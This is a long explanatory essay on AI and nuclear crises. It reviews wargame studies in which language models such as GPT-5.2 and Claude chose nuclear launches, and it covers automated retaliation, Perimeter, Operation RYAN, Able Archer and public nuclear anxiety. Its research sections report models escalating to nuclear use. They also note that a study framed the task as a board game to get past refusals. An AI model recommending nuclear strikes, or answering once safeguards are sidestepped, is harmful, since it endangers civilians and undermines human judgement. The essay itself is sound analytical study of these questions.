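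Touchent suggests that Japanese writing associates nuclear weapons with their victims, and that models learn this association. Claude Sonnet's reasoning in the winning version used moral words in 80 per cent of Japanese runs and 43 per cent of English ones. In English, the model launched in 1 of the 13 runs with moral words and in 11 of the 17 without them. The moral words may not have caused the restraint, since the model produces its reasoning and decision together.

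Japan's history probably doesn't fully explain the models' restraint in Japanese. Prompts in French also cut Claude Sonnet's launches in the winning version to zero, but they raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 53 per cent to 100. The Japanese name of Hiroshima appeared only once in 8,646 transcripts. Claude Opus translated the prompts, which could have introduced small differences in tone. Favouring its own family of models can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 3.1 Pro also became more restrained in Japanese.

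### Reducing escalation

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) tried two simple ways to make a model less aggressive. They tested one small model, Mistral-7B, in a simplified form of Rivera's game and ran each version ten times. The game scores each action for escalation, from −2 for peaceful steps to 60 for a nuclear attack.

The researchers first changed the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. They also added short texts to the prompt: a summary of research on escalation, an instruction to think privately about balancing goals against risk, and an instruction to think privately about ways to de-escalate.

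| Version | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, original prompt | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Summary of research | Not stated | 8% |
| Think about goals and risk | 4.61 | 28% |
| Think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The original version produced about six nuclear actions across ten runs, and the de-escalation instruction reduced this to zero. Asking the model to work through the problem helped much more than giving it facts about escalation.

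Lowering the temperature is a less reliable fix than these results suggest, because it makes a model's most likely answer even more likely. Suppose a model answers with one word, either "strike" or "talks", and has a 10 per cent chance of choosing a nuclear strike at temperature 1. Halving the temperature squares the odds in favour of talks, raising them from 9:1 to 81:1, so the chance of a strike falls to about 1.2 per cent. If the chance of a strike had started at 90 per cent, it would rise to about 98.8 per cent. Lowering the temperature would therefore not help with a model like GPT-5.2, which launched almost every time in Touchent's test.

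Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their experiment is too limited to support that conclusion, because it tested one small model in a game that began without a crisis. They also didn't measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so a model that gave in to every demand could have scored well. If 50 extra words can make a model much less aggressive, other words can probably make it more aggressive.

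Panda and Reddie suggest a slower remedy, in which strategists write more about restraint, ways out of a crisis and how to tolerate defeat, and future models learn from that writing. Nobody has shown how much of this writing it would take to change a model's choices.

### Fear in the models' text

Payne suggests that the models may have used nuclear weapons so readily partly because they lack human fear. Fear helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, whereas the models mostly discussed nuclear weapons as tools. GPT-5.2 tried to spare cities even when it escalated, but it never expressed horror. Payne also suggests that human restraint may be weaker than it looks, and that no crisis has yet tested it hard enough to show this.

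The models reasoned about fear as a cause of their opponents' behaviour, though they didn't always predict its effects. Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would avoid nuclear weapons because it feared Gemini's much larger arsenal, and was badly wrong. Claude considered whether desperation might overcome an opponent's reluctance to use nuclear weapons.

None of this text is good evidence of what a model feels, if it feels anything. A model that has learned from human writing can produce sentences about dread or cold calculation without having either. The prompts also influenced the tone. Payne gave the models characters to play, so when Claude expressed worry about its "personal legacy", it was playing the leader of a declining power. Touchent asked for strategic advice, which discourages emotional language, so a lack of fearful words doesn't prove that a model felt no fear.

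Researchers can measure whether the words correlate with different choices, as the moral words did in Touchent's English runs. They could test this directly by adding or removing descriptions of the victims while keeping everything else the same.

### From a game to a real crisis

Most of these experiments used invented countries, but when the countries are real, models' answers vary by country. In Jensen's benchmark, models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of escalation answers when they advised North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. These differences may reflect the countries' nuclear policies rather than bias. A quarter of the sampled answers for China mentioned its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. In an earlier benchmark on general foreign policy, also led by Jensen, however, models were most aggressive when they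 played the United States or Britain, according to Elbaum and Panter.

The models also faced no real consequences. Touchent presented the task as a board game because several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer direct questions about a nuclear strike. Someone who asked one of these models about a real war might therefore get a refusal instead of a recommendation. Tangermann cites Tong Zhao, a nuclear security expert at Princeton, who doubts that models understand stakes as people do.

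But people who play wargames don't face real consequences either, and League and Dawson note that such games push human players toward action. Payne, Touchent, and Jensen and colleagues didn't test people on the same tasks, so their studies can't show how much of the escalation is specific to AI.

The results may also be out of date. The newest models in these three studies are GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, and companies have since released newer generations. Scale AI's December summary of the benchmark, *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), covers the same eight models and warns against using the results to rank them.

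Only one test here covers a later generation of models, and it is informal. Fitoussi (2026), in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, asked models whether to destroy a missile battery about to kill 1,000 of their own civilians, when the strike would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose to strike in 0 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American, 21 when they came from a fictional country and 27 when they were Chinese. Claude Opus 5.5, a model from the same family, didn't show this pattern. The test suggests that newer models can still be very sensitive to a country's name, although the question wasn't about using nuclear weapons.

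In Payne's game, the models made the decisions, and their choices took effect at once. Payne doesn't think any government is likely to hand over launch decisions to a model. A model is more likely to summarise intelligence, predict what an enemy will do or draft a list of options, and a person could reject its advice. The main danger is therefore more likely to come from the model's advice than from a sudden nuclear strike it launches itself. For example, it could leave out a concession that a leader might have accepted, or confidently predict that the enemy is bluffing.

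These experiments didn't test whether people would notice such mistakes. Jensen and colleagues recommend studying people and models together to find out whether a model's tendencies change the final decision. A useful experiment would give experienced officials the same crisis with no AI advice, with advice from a restrained model and with advice from an aggressive one, then compare their choices.

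## Whether automated retaliation makes threats more credible

A government might give a launch decision to a machine to convince an enemy that the government can't back down. Lowther and McGiffin's reason for automation is mainly speed, but this one comes from an old problem in nuclear strategy. A country that fires nuclear weapons at a nuclear-armed enemy will probably suffer a nuclear attack in return, so the enemy may not believe a threat to do so.

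### Giving up the freedom to back down

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished threats that people believe automatically from threats that have to be made believable. Nobody doubted that American troops would defend California, but Schelling had heard French people doubt that the United States would fire missiles at Russia to defend France.

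Schelling argued that a country can make a threat more believable by removing its own option to back down. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, and an enemy that sees the fire knows the army will have to fight. In the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses, a driver could throw the steering wheel out of the window to show the other that he can no longer swerve.

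Leaders have tried to make threats more credible by saying that retaliation would be automatic. In 1959 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the United States sent tanks into Berlin, Soviet rockets would "fly automatically". Some French commentators proposed a law to put France's nuclear force beyond civilian control. Schelling thought such commitments were hard to make convincing because the Soviet Union would expect American leaders to reconsider and find a reason to give it "one more chance". A machine seems to solve this problem because it would reconsider only if someone had programmed it to.

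### How certain a threat needs to be

Schelling's own mathematics is a reason not to build such a machine. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) considers a target that gains 1 if it defies a threat and gets away with it, and loses X if the threat is carried out. If p is the probability of punishment, the threat works when:

p > 1 ÷ (1 + X)

As in Waltz's argument, a small probability is enough if the target has much more to lose than to gain.

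A threat can also go off by accident, even if the target obeys. Schelling assumes that this risk rises with p, much as a guard dog that is more likely to bite intruders is also more likely to bite visitors. Call the accident risk a × p. If the country making the threat gains 1 when it works and loses Y in an accident, the threat is worth making only when:

p < 1 ÷ (a × (1 + Y))

Suppose X is 99, Y is 999 and a is 1 in 100. The threat is then worth making only if p is between 1 and 10 per cent. A machine that was certain to punish defiance would have a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster by accident, and on average the country would lose nine times what it hoped to gain. If a were only 1 in 2,000, a threat that was certain to be carried out would be worth making, but a less certain one would still be better. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real accident rate, but the formula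 shows that a country does best with the lowest p that still makes the threat work.

Schelling also argued that countries already make uncertain threats without a special machine. In a crisis, a false alarm, a panicking officer or a misunderstanding could start a war that neither government wanted. He called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". Such a threat can deter an enemy that doesn't believe any leader would deliberately choose nuclear war.

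### Perimeter

In the 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has built a doomsday machine that will automatically destroy life on Earth after a nuclear attack. It has told no one, so the machine couldn't deter the rogue American general who has sent bombers to attack. The real Soviet system, Perimeter, was also secret. It came into service in 1985 and has been an open secret only since 1993, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*.

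Soviet leaders considered a fully automatic system in the early 1980s but eventually left the final decision to a small group of duty officers, according to a Council on Foreign Relations article that draws on David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*. The best-known description of Perimeter is Nicholas Thompson's *Wired* article, excerpted in Isegoria's *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009). According to Thompson, the system lay mostly dormant until a senior official switched it on during a crisis. It then monitored seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors, and gave launch authority to a bunker crew only if it detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil and had lost contact with the General Staff.

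If the crew decided to launch, rockets would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles. Perimeter checked for an attack and transferred authority, while people decided whether to switch it on and whether to fire. Lowther and McGiffin's follow-up article in War on the Rocks leaves out the crew and the explosion sensors, which makes Perimeter sound more automatic than other accounts do.

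It is hard to know how much of a safeguard the crew was. When Thompson (2009) asked Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who knew the system, what he would do if alone in the bunker, he said he didn't know whether he would launch. Soldiers train to follow checklists, and a crew that had lost contact with Moscow would have had few ways to check what had happened.

The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009) quotes Thompson's explanation that Soviet officials kept Perimeter secret because they were secretive in general and feared that the United States would find a way to disable it. Thompson found a third reason more interesting, which was that they had also built the system to restrain themselves. Secrecy did not weaken this restraint, because a leader who received a doubtful warning could still switch Perimeter on and wait, knowing that the country could retaliate if the warning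 turned out to be real and the leadership died.

This makes Perimeter a poor example of Schelling's kind of commitment, because it gave leaders a reason to delay a decision instead of removing the decision, as throwing away the steering wheel does. But RAND lists a false sign of attack from the system as one of three main routes to an accidental nuclear war.

Perimeter's current state is uncertain. In 2019 Lowther and McGiffin cited Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's missile forces in the 1990s, as saying that it still worked and that Russia had improved it. Yarynich had earlier told Thompson that upgrades were continuing. But both men were retired, and neither statement shows whether Russia has added AI or still leaves the final decision to a crew.

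### An experiment with British MPs and citizens

No government has publicly made a nuclear threat and shown that a machine would carry it out, so there are no real cases to study. In *Delegating Destruction*, the political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) used surveys in Britain to test whether automated launch could help a government get its way, though they consider it extremely dangerous.

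In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin keeps control of the launch, while in the other, Russian AI will launch automatically if early-warning systems detect NATO missiles or aircraft. British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order and, in the automated version, that the system is on.

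Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment with 800 citizens in September 2023, about 1,060 citizens in February 2024 and 117 MPs in October 2024. Each citizen saw either the human or the automated version, while each MP saw both in random order. The table shows how answers to the automated version differed from answers to the human one.

| Question | First group of citizens | Second group of citizens | MPs |
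|---|---|---|---|
| Would Russia use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line? | 12.3 points more likely | More likely | No significant difference; about 39% in both versions |
| Should Britain help NATO cross the line? | Less support | No significant difference | About 9 points less support |
| Might Russia use a nuclear weapon by mistake? | Over 13 points more likely | More likely | No significant difference |

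The Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg reports that citizens were over 13 per cent more likely to believe that Russia would use nuclear weapons. In the paper, that increase is 12.3 percentage points, and the figure of just over 13 is for accidental use.

Most people did not change their view. A shift of 9 percentage points amounts to only 10 or 11 of the 117 MPs. In the first group of citizens, 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing Putin's line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9 per cent when Putin kept control, yet between 42 and 47 per cent still supported crossing it. The experiment suggests that automation could matter in a close decision, but it does not suggest that most people would give in.

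The results for MPs also fit Schelling's theory only partly. In the theory, a machine makes people back down by convincing them that the threat is real, but the MPs backed down slightly more without finding nuclear use any more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates because nobody can bargain with a computer. MPs may also have thought that an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse to offer voters for backing down.

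The 9-point gap among the MPs could also be due to chance. If automation made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear about 2 per cent of the time. But the MPs answered three main questions, so the chance of a result that unlikely on at least one of them could be as high as 6 per cent.

The wording may also matter. The first group of citizens read that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed this sentence for the second group, because a real system might let a person override it, and the effect on support for crossing the line was no longer statistically significant. People may plausibly find a machine less frightening when somebody can still stop it, though this doesn't prove that the sentence caused the first result.

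### Bluffing about a machine

In the experiment, intelligence agencies established whether the machine was real. A real target would have to guess, and a government could lie. Suppose a target would put the chance of nuclear use at 52 per cent if it were sure a machine was in control, and at 40 per cent if it were sure a person was. If it thinks there is a one in four chance that the machine is real, its estimate should be 43 per cent. A government could therefore make its threat slightly more frightening by falsely claiming to have the machine.

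This also makes it harder for a government that is telling the truth to be believed. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that it could demonstrate the system, announce it publicly so that backing down would be embarrassing, or tell the other side privately. A demonstration could show that the software works, but not that it controls real missiles or that nobody can switch it off. Schelling noticed that the evidence needed to prove a threat can also help an enemy defeat it. For example, details that made an automated launch system believable might help hackers.

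The most difficult trade-off is whether to include an off switch. If the leader can turn the machine off, the enemy can still hope to avoid retaliation, as it could if a human made the decision. Removing the switch makes the threat more believable, but then nobody can stop a mistake.

### Does the United States need one?

The experiment gives little support to Lowther and McGiffin's proposal because it tested a different kind of threat. They want to deter a nuclear attack on the United States. A threat to retaliate for that is already fairly believable, but they worry that the president might be unable to give the order in time. In the experiment, a country threatens to use nuclear weapons to protect a conquest, a threat that people have much more reason to doubt.

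Automation might therefore be more useful to an aggressor than to the United States. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) points out that Perimeter was basically defensive, whereas a future system could help a country keep territory it had seized.

Lowther and McGiffin's system would have an off switch, but the president would turn on its automatic mode in a crisis, when a false alarm would be most dangerous. *Strangelove redux* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2019) responds to the proposal with the case of Petrov. In automatic mode, the final decision would no longer involve the kind of judgement he exercised.

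The weapons analyst Luke O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, adds that an enemy would try to deceive the system. Before a war, the enemy could feed false data to American sensors, and once fighting began, it could destroy sensors and communication links. If the software treated missing data as a sign of attack, it could start a nuclear war, but if it ignored missing data, it could fail to retaliate. Lowther and McGiffin mention a program that plays Go at a superhuman level, but O'Brien replies that a Go player can always see where the pieces are.

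Hacking could also make deterrence fail, because a government that thought it could switch off an enemy's dead hand might be more willing to strike first. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, ran war games with officials, military officers and academics, some of whom could exploit a weakness in the enemy's nuclear command system. Many did so, and in one scenario between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with this ability launched a nuclear attack.

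O'Brien also doubts that the United States has the problem the system is meant to solve. Over long distances, Russia's hypersonic glider is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so it gives leaders more warning. Cruise missiles fired from submarines could reach Washington with little warning, but that danger has existed for decades. Some American missile submarines are always at sea, and an attack on Washington wouldn't destroy them.

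Lowther and McGiffin could reply that a submarine still needs an order, and that everyone able to give one might be dead. O'Brien suggests adopting Britain's practice of leaving letters for submarine captains. Like a dead hand, a letter would provide for retaliation after the leader's death, but the captain would have time to find out what had happened. Retaliation wouldn't be certain, because the captain could still misjudge the situation or refuse to fire, but by Schelling's formula it wouldn't need to be certain to deter an attack.

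## How fear of attack changes what governments do

A dead hand is one response to the fear of a surprise attack. Governments have also built more missiles, put forces on higher alert, spied on each other and sometimes negotiated. Several of these responses frighten the other side, so fear can make a war more likely even when neither government wants one.

### How two frightened governments could start a war

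Suppose being struck first costs a country 100, striking first costs it 50, and peace costs nothing. If p is the chance that the enemy is about to attack, waiting costs 100p on average, so the country does better by striking first when:

p > 50 ÷ 100, or one half

If a government's missiles could destroy most enemy missiles in their silos, its losses from striking first might be only 20, and the threshold would fall to one fifth.

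Now suppose each of two governments thinks there is a 15 per cent chance that the other is planning an attack. With a threshold of 20 per cent, neither would strike. But each also thinks that, even if the other has no such plan, there is a 10 per cent chance that it will strike out of fear. The total chance of attack is then:

0.15 + 0.85 × 0.10 = 0.235, or 23.5 per cent

That is above the threshold, so each government now has a reason to strike. If each realises that the other has made the same calculation, it should be almost certain of being attacked. With a threshold of one half, the same fears would not give either government a reason to strike.

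These numbers are invented. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational players could become trapped in this way, with each one's fear increasing the other's. One remedy is to make a first strike less useful. If both countries have a secure second-strike capability, striking first might mean a loss of 90, and the threshold would rise to 90 per cent. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), Schelling argued for forces that don't have to fire at the first warning of attack.

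Fear also affects how a government sets up its warning system. Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* that such a system can misidentify a bomber as a seagull or a seagull as a bomber. A government that is terrified of missing a real attack will probably accept more false alarms.

### Operation RYAN

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told a conference of its officers that the new American administration was preparing for war and might launch a nuclear first strike. The KGB and Soviet military intelligence made looking for signs of one their top priority. They called the effort RYAN, a Russian acronym for "nuclear missile attack". The most detailed American account is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board.

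Soviet leaders had real weaknesses to worry about. Their bombers were not on alert, and most of their missile submarines were usually in port. The United States was developing missiles accurate enough to destroy silos. NATO also planned to put Pershing II missiles in West Germany from late 1983. The Soviets calculated that these would cut the warning of an attack on Moscow to about eight minutes, but they wrongly assumed that the missile had a range of 2,500 kilometres. It could fly only 1,800, which was not far enough to reach Moscow from the planned bases.

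Many American officials thought the Soviet Union was pretending to be afraid to stop the NATO deployment. A 1997 CIA study concluded that the fear was more genuine than feigned. Andropov's own view is less clear. The historian Simon Miles reports in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that in July 1981 Andropov told the head of the East German secret police that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one. Andropov may have been unsure, or he may have exaggerated the danger to his own officers to make them work harder.

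The signs that Soviet and allied intelligence officers were to look for in the West included:

- unusually full car parks at government offices
- officials suddenly leaving receptions, dinners and balls
- large blood drives
- movements of gold, fine jewellery and rare paintings
- museums closing to evacuate their collections
- the mass slaughter of livestock

Each sign makes some sense. A government that expected a nuclear war might well collect blood, for example. But most of the signs also appear for ordinary reasons. The final list, not ready until 1986, had 292 items. If each independently had a 1 per cent chance of appearing in a peaceful fortnight, about three would appear on average, and the chance of seeing at least one would be 95 per cent.

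Officers also had reasons to report them. From February 1983, KGB offices in NATO countries had to send a report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing new. Much of what is known about the London office comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer there who was secretly working for Britain. None of the London officers assigned to RYAN believed an attack was near, and two of them told their chief Moscow was mistaken. Yet the office kept sending alarming material because Moscow kept asking for it.

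In March 1984 the London office sent Moscow a top-priority cable, marked "of strategic importance", about a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, an air base in southern England. The information came from a British newspaper. The office also reported a local blood donor campaign, and Moscow singled out that report for praise. The cables usually left out their sources and context, so a reader in Moscow could easily mistake a newspaper story for secret intelligence. The Advisory Board described a cycle in which worried leaders demanded more reports and the reports made them more worried.

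The United States may have added to the problem by accident. The FBI told the board that some double agents under American control had passed on material that could suggest plans for a first strike.

### The computer that scored Soviet strength

The KGB also began using a computer model in 1979, according to the board. About 200 employees fed it data on some 40,000 military, political and economic factors, each with its own weight. The designers reportedly chose factors they thought had decided the Second World War. The model fixed the combined power of the United States at 100 and scored the Soviet Union relative to that.

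| Soviet score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | The model's result in 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold, below which the Soviet Union would be dangerously inferior |

The KGB reportedly sent the results each month to the Politburo, the small group that ran the country. If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military were to tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. According to a partly censored passage of the review, the Soviet Union would then attack within a few weeks, but the source of that claim is censored. The board found no evidence that the Politburo had made any plans based on the score.

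The model's main weakness was the KGB analysts' assumption that the United States might attack if it ever became much stronger than the Soviet Union. This led them to treat a measure of relative strength as a warning of attack. Because the data included the Soviet budget, workforce and currency reserves, a weak Soviet economy could make an American attack look more likely even if nothing had changed in Washington. The years from 1945 to 1949 were evidence against the assumption, because only the United States had nuclear weapons then and it did not attack the Soviet Union.

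The board suspected that the model appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers, and a single number seemed scientific. Miles doubts that the model mattered much. He found in East German and Czechoslovak archives that RYAN was still mostly a research project in late 1983. Vladimir Kryuchkov, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, told the East Germans a month before Able Archer that the fundamental decisions were still to come. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign spies, thought the whole effort was a waste of time.

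These accounts may partly describe different things. The KGB could have had a working program that scored national strength while still arguing over how a computer should combine the warning signs. Either way, there is little evidence that Soviet leaders would have gone to war because of the computer's results.

### Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, a yearly exercise in which headquarters staff rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. That year NATO tested new release procedures and added a simulated move through several stages of alert. Some American aircraft crews also practised taxiing out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads.

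The Soviet reaction was unusually strong. According to the Advisory Board, Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions, and helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. Air force units in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert, and some stopped all other flights, probably to have as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, noticed some of this and advised against raising the American alert level in response.

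The board concluded that the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger" without meaning to. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) calls the board's review the strongest evidence so far that the danger was real, and suggests that Perroots's decision may have ended the scare.

Miles thinks there was no war scare to end. He gives several reasons:

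- East German officers knew the plot of the exercise in advance, and their spy at NATO headquarters reported no sign of preparations for war.
- Soviet officers were listening to NATO's nuclear communications and believed they would recognise a real order.
- The Politburo held an emergency meeting after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in September. At its first meeting after Able Archer, it discussed only domestic matters.
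- The popular story depends heavily on Gordievsky's memory, and no one has found the urgent telegram that he described.

He also notes that the General Staff accepted Petrov's judgement in September that the satellite alarm was false, which would be surprising if its officers expected an attack.

The two sides disagree about when the Soviet alert ended. Miles says it ended on 9 November, the day the exercise reached the use of nuclear weapons. If so, Soviet forces relaxed just when a disguised attack would have been most likely, which suggests they didn't expect one. The board says only that the alert was over by 11 November, the last day of the exercise. An alert that lasted until then would fit better with real fear of an attack.

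The evidence for the alert is good, and it does not depend on Gordievsky, who apparently knew nothing about it. But the board admitted that the depth of Soviet concern was hard to judge, and American intelligence detected no large-scale preparations for war. The Politburo's silence is strong evidence for Miles's view, although the KGB's archives remain largely closed and retired officials had reasons to play down a panic. Soviet commanders probably took precautions against an attack that their leaders thought unlikely. These precautions were risky because NATO could have misread them, but they fell far short of a decision to strike.

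The board was most critical of American intelligence, which had declared in 1984 that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of war. It wanted analysts to estimate how likely each explanation was and how much harm wrongly rejecting it would do. An analyst who saw only a 20 per cent chance that the fear was genuine could still have recommended a less provocative exercise, because the change would have had few drawbacks.

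A Soviet official could have defended RYAN in the same way, since a surprise attack was unlikely but would have been disastrous. Much depends on how a government responds to the warning. Besides collecting reports, the Soviet Union cut the time its on-duty missile submarines needed to launch from four hours before 1980 to 20 minutes by 1985. This made a surprise attack less likely to succeed but left less time to discover a mistake.

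### RYAN and modern AI

The fears of RYAN's designers shaped what it collected. Its officers had long lists of signs that an attack was coming, but apparently no list of signs that one was not, such as senior officials going on holiday. A better system would have counted reassuring signs too, kept the source attached to every report, and tested the list on past years in which no attack came. The East German spy at NATO headquarters could see whether NATO was preparing for war far more directly than an officer counting parked cars could.

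A modern AI system could have some of the same problems. Its developers choose the data it learns from, and officers who know what their superiors fear may give it mostly alarming reports. If its warnings then lead officers to collect more reports of the same kind, it could become more confident without gaining any new information.

But RYAN is only an analogy for modern AI. As far as outsiders know, specialists chose the factors and weights in its computer model, whereas machine learning finds patterns in examples. Developers can also test a modern system on data it has not seen, at least for events that have happened before. RYAN's best-documented failures were human, and officers in London would have sent the same reports if clerks had processed them instead of a computer. The case is useful evidence of how an organisation can mislead its own warning system, but it does not show that a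 computer nearly started a war.

### What fear left behind

The American "missile gap" was another case of exaggerated fear. In 1957 the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Some official American forecasts then put the Soviet force at hundreds of intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s, and John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in the 1960 election. By September 1961, helped by satellite photographs, US intelligence had cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The United States was ahead but still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967, though fear of a gap was not the only reason. The Soviet Union built up its forces too, and by about 1970 it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

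Governments also tried to protect their people. In the 1960s American officials marked fallout shelters in public buildings and stocked many of them with food and water. In the spring of 1984, according to press reports that the board cites, Soviet volunteers went from door to door explaining what to do when the sirens sounded. Shelters can save lives, but an enemy may see them as preparation for starting a war. In January 1984 Kryuchkov told KGB officers that American talk of surviving a nuclear war was psychological preparation for one. RYAN's targets included the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which President Carter had created in 1979 to handle civil defence and natural disasters.

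Continuity-of-government plans, which are meant to keep a state running after an attack on its capital, raise the same difficulty. The United States dug command centres into mountains near Washington and built a secret bunker for Congress under a hotel in West Virginia. The Soviet Union built many underground command posts in and around Moscow. These plans support deterrence by making it harder to destroy a government before it can retaliate. But a leader who moves to a bunker during a crisis may appear to be about to attack, and RYAN's officers had orders to watch for information about President Reagan's airborne command post. The plans have also lasted, and the US government used its own after the terrorist attacks of September 2001, which were not nuclear.

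Fear of helping an enemy also produced lasting secrecy. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment someone produces it, unless the government decides otherwise. Some of this secrecy is clearly justified, but secrecy also makes mistakes harder to learn from. When American intelligence agencies accepted in 1988 that RYAN reflected real fear, they put the finding in a tightly restricted annex that most policymakers never saw. The National Security Archive asked for the board's review in 2004, and the government released it in 2015 with many passages still blacked out.

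The president's sole authority over nuclear weapons began partly as a restraint. In August 1945, after the destruction of Nagasaki, President Truman ordered the military to drop no more atomic bombs without his permission. Once missiles could arrive within half an hour, sole authority also served to allow a quick response, because one person can decide faster than a cabinet or Congress. Fear of a surprise attack therefore made it harder to add other people to the decision.

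The Soviet Union had a similar problem. The board thought that probably no more than three political leaders could authorise a launch, and that the general secretary might decide alone if time was very short. In November 1983 the general secretary was Andropov, who had held the post for a year and was seriously ill. He died three months later. His successor, Konstantin Chernenko, was also ill and died after 13 months in office.

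### Where fear helped

Fear also led governments to cooperate. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, which at first carried typed messages instead of speech so that each side had time to translate and think. In August they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

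Schelling argued in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, first published in 1960, that a country could improve its own military position by cooperating with its enemy against surprise attack. In the earlier example, a hotline lowers each side's estimate that the other is about to strike. Missiles that can survive an attack raise the threshold for striking first. Adding missiles that can destroy silos lowers it, even if the government building them only wants to feel safe.

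Fear's role in Reagan's change of course after 1983 is harder to judge. A week after Able Archer, he wrote in his diary that Soviet leaders were so "paranoid about being attacked" that the United States should tell them it had no such intention. In January 1984 he gave a conciliatory speech calling for talks. In June, after reading a CIA summary of Soviet war preparations, he called the events "really scary", according to Jones and colleagues.

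Able Archer was probably not the main cause of the change. Reagan read the CIA summary five months after the speech, and his worries about nuclear war had begun before the exercise. In October 1983 a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas had left him "greatly depressed". Robert McFarlane, then his national security adviser, later recalled that Reagan had always planned to build up American strength before negotiating. Fear may have made Reagan more willing to reassure Moscow, but he also needed a Soviet leader who could negotiate. Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985, and in 1987 he and Reagan signed a treaty eliminating the Pershing II missiles and the Soviet missiles that threatened Western Europe. The treaty lasted until 2019.

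## What fear of nuclear war does to the public

Unlike governments, most people can't respond to fear of a nuclear attack by building missiles or opening talks. Researchers have therefore looked for the effects of that fear in people's mental health, what children expect of the future, how much people save and whether they protest.

### Measuring nuclear anxiety

*Nuclear Anxiety Amid the Russian-Ukrainian War 2022 (RUW-22)* (Riad, Drobov and colleagues, 2023) defines nuclear anxiety as "fear of nuclear war and of its consequences". It is not a psychiatric diagnosis. Some researchers measure it with a single question, such as how often a person has feared nuclear war in the past month. Others use longer tests, such as Newcomb's 1986 Nuclear Attitudes Questionnaire, which has 15 items covering nuclear concern, nuclear denial, nuclear support and fear of the future.

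Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than 50 studies, mostly of American adults. When researchers asked what emotions nuclear war brought to mind, the typical person named fear, terror and worry, yet the typical person seldom worried about it. A survey that asks whether nuclear war is frightening will therefore find much more anxiety than one that asks how often people worry about it.

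### Children in the Cold War

In 1962 and 1963 the psychologist Sibylle Escalona and her colleagues asked 311 New York children aged 10 to 17 what the world might be like in ten years. One child's whole answer was "We be dead." The researchers avoided referring directly to war, but 70 per cent of the children brought up war or peace (Escalona, 1964, *Children's responses to the nuclear war threat*). Of the children who mentioned war, 35 per cent thought a destructive one was very possible.

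Escalona's team collected some of the answers in October and November 1962, around the time of the Cuban missile crisis, which probably raised the figure. Escalona believed that uncertainty about the future was harming children's development, because they could see that adults had no answer to the danger. But the team had asked only about expectations and had not measured development. Another psychologist, Milton Schwebel, surveyed children after the Berlin crisis of 1961. According to The Harvard Crimson (1984), he also found that children feared nuclear war and that many expected it.

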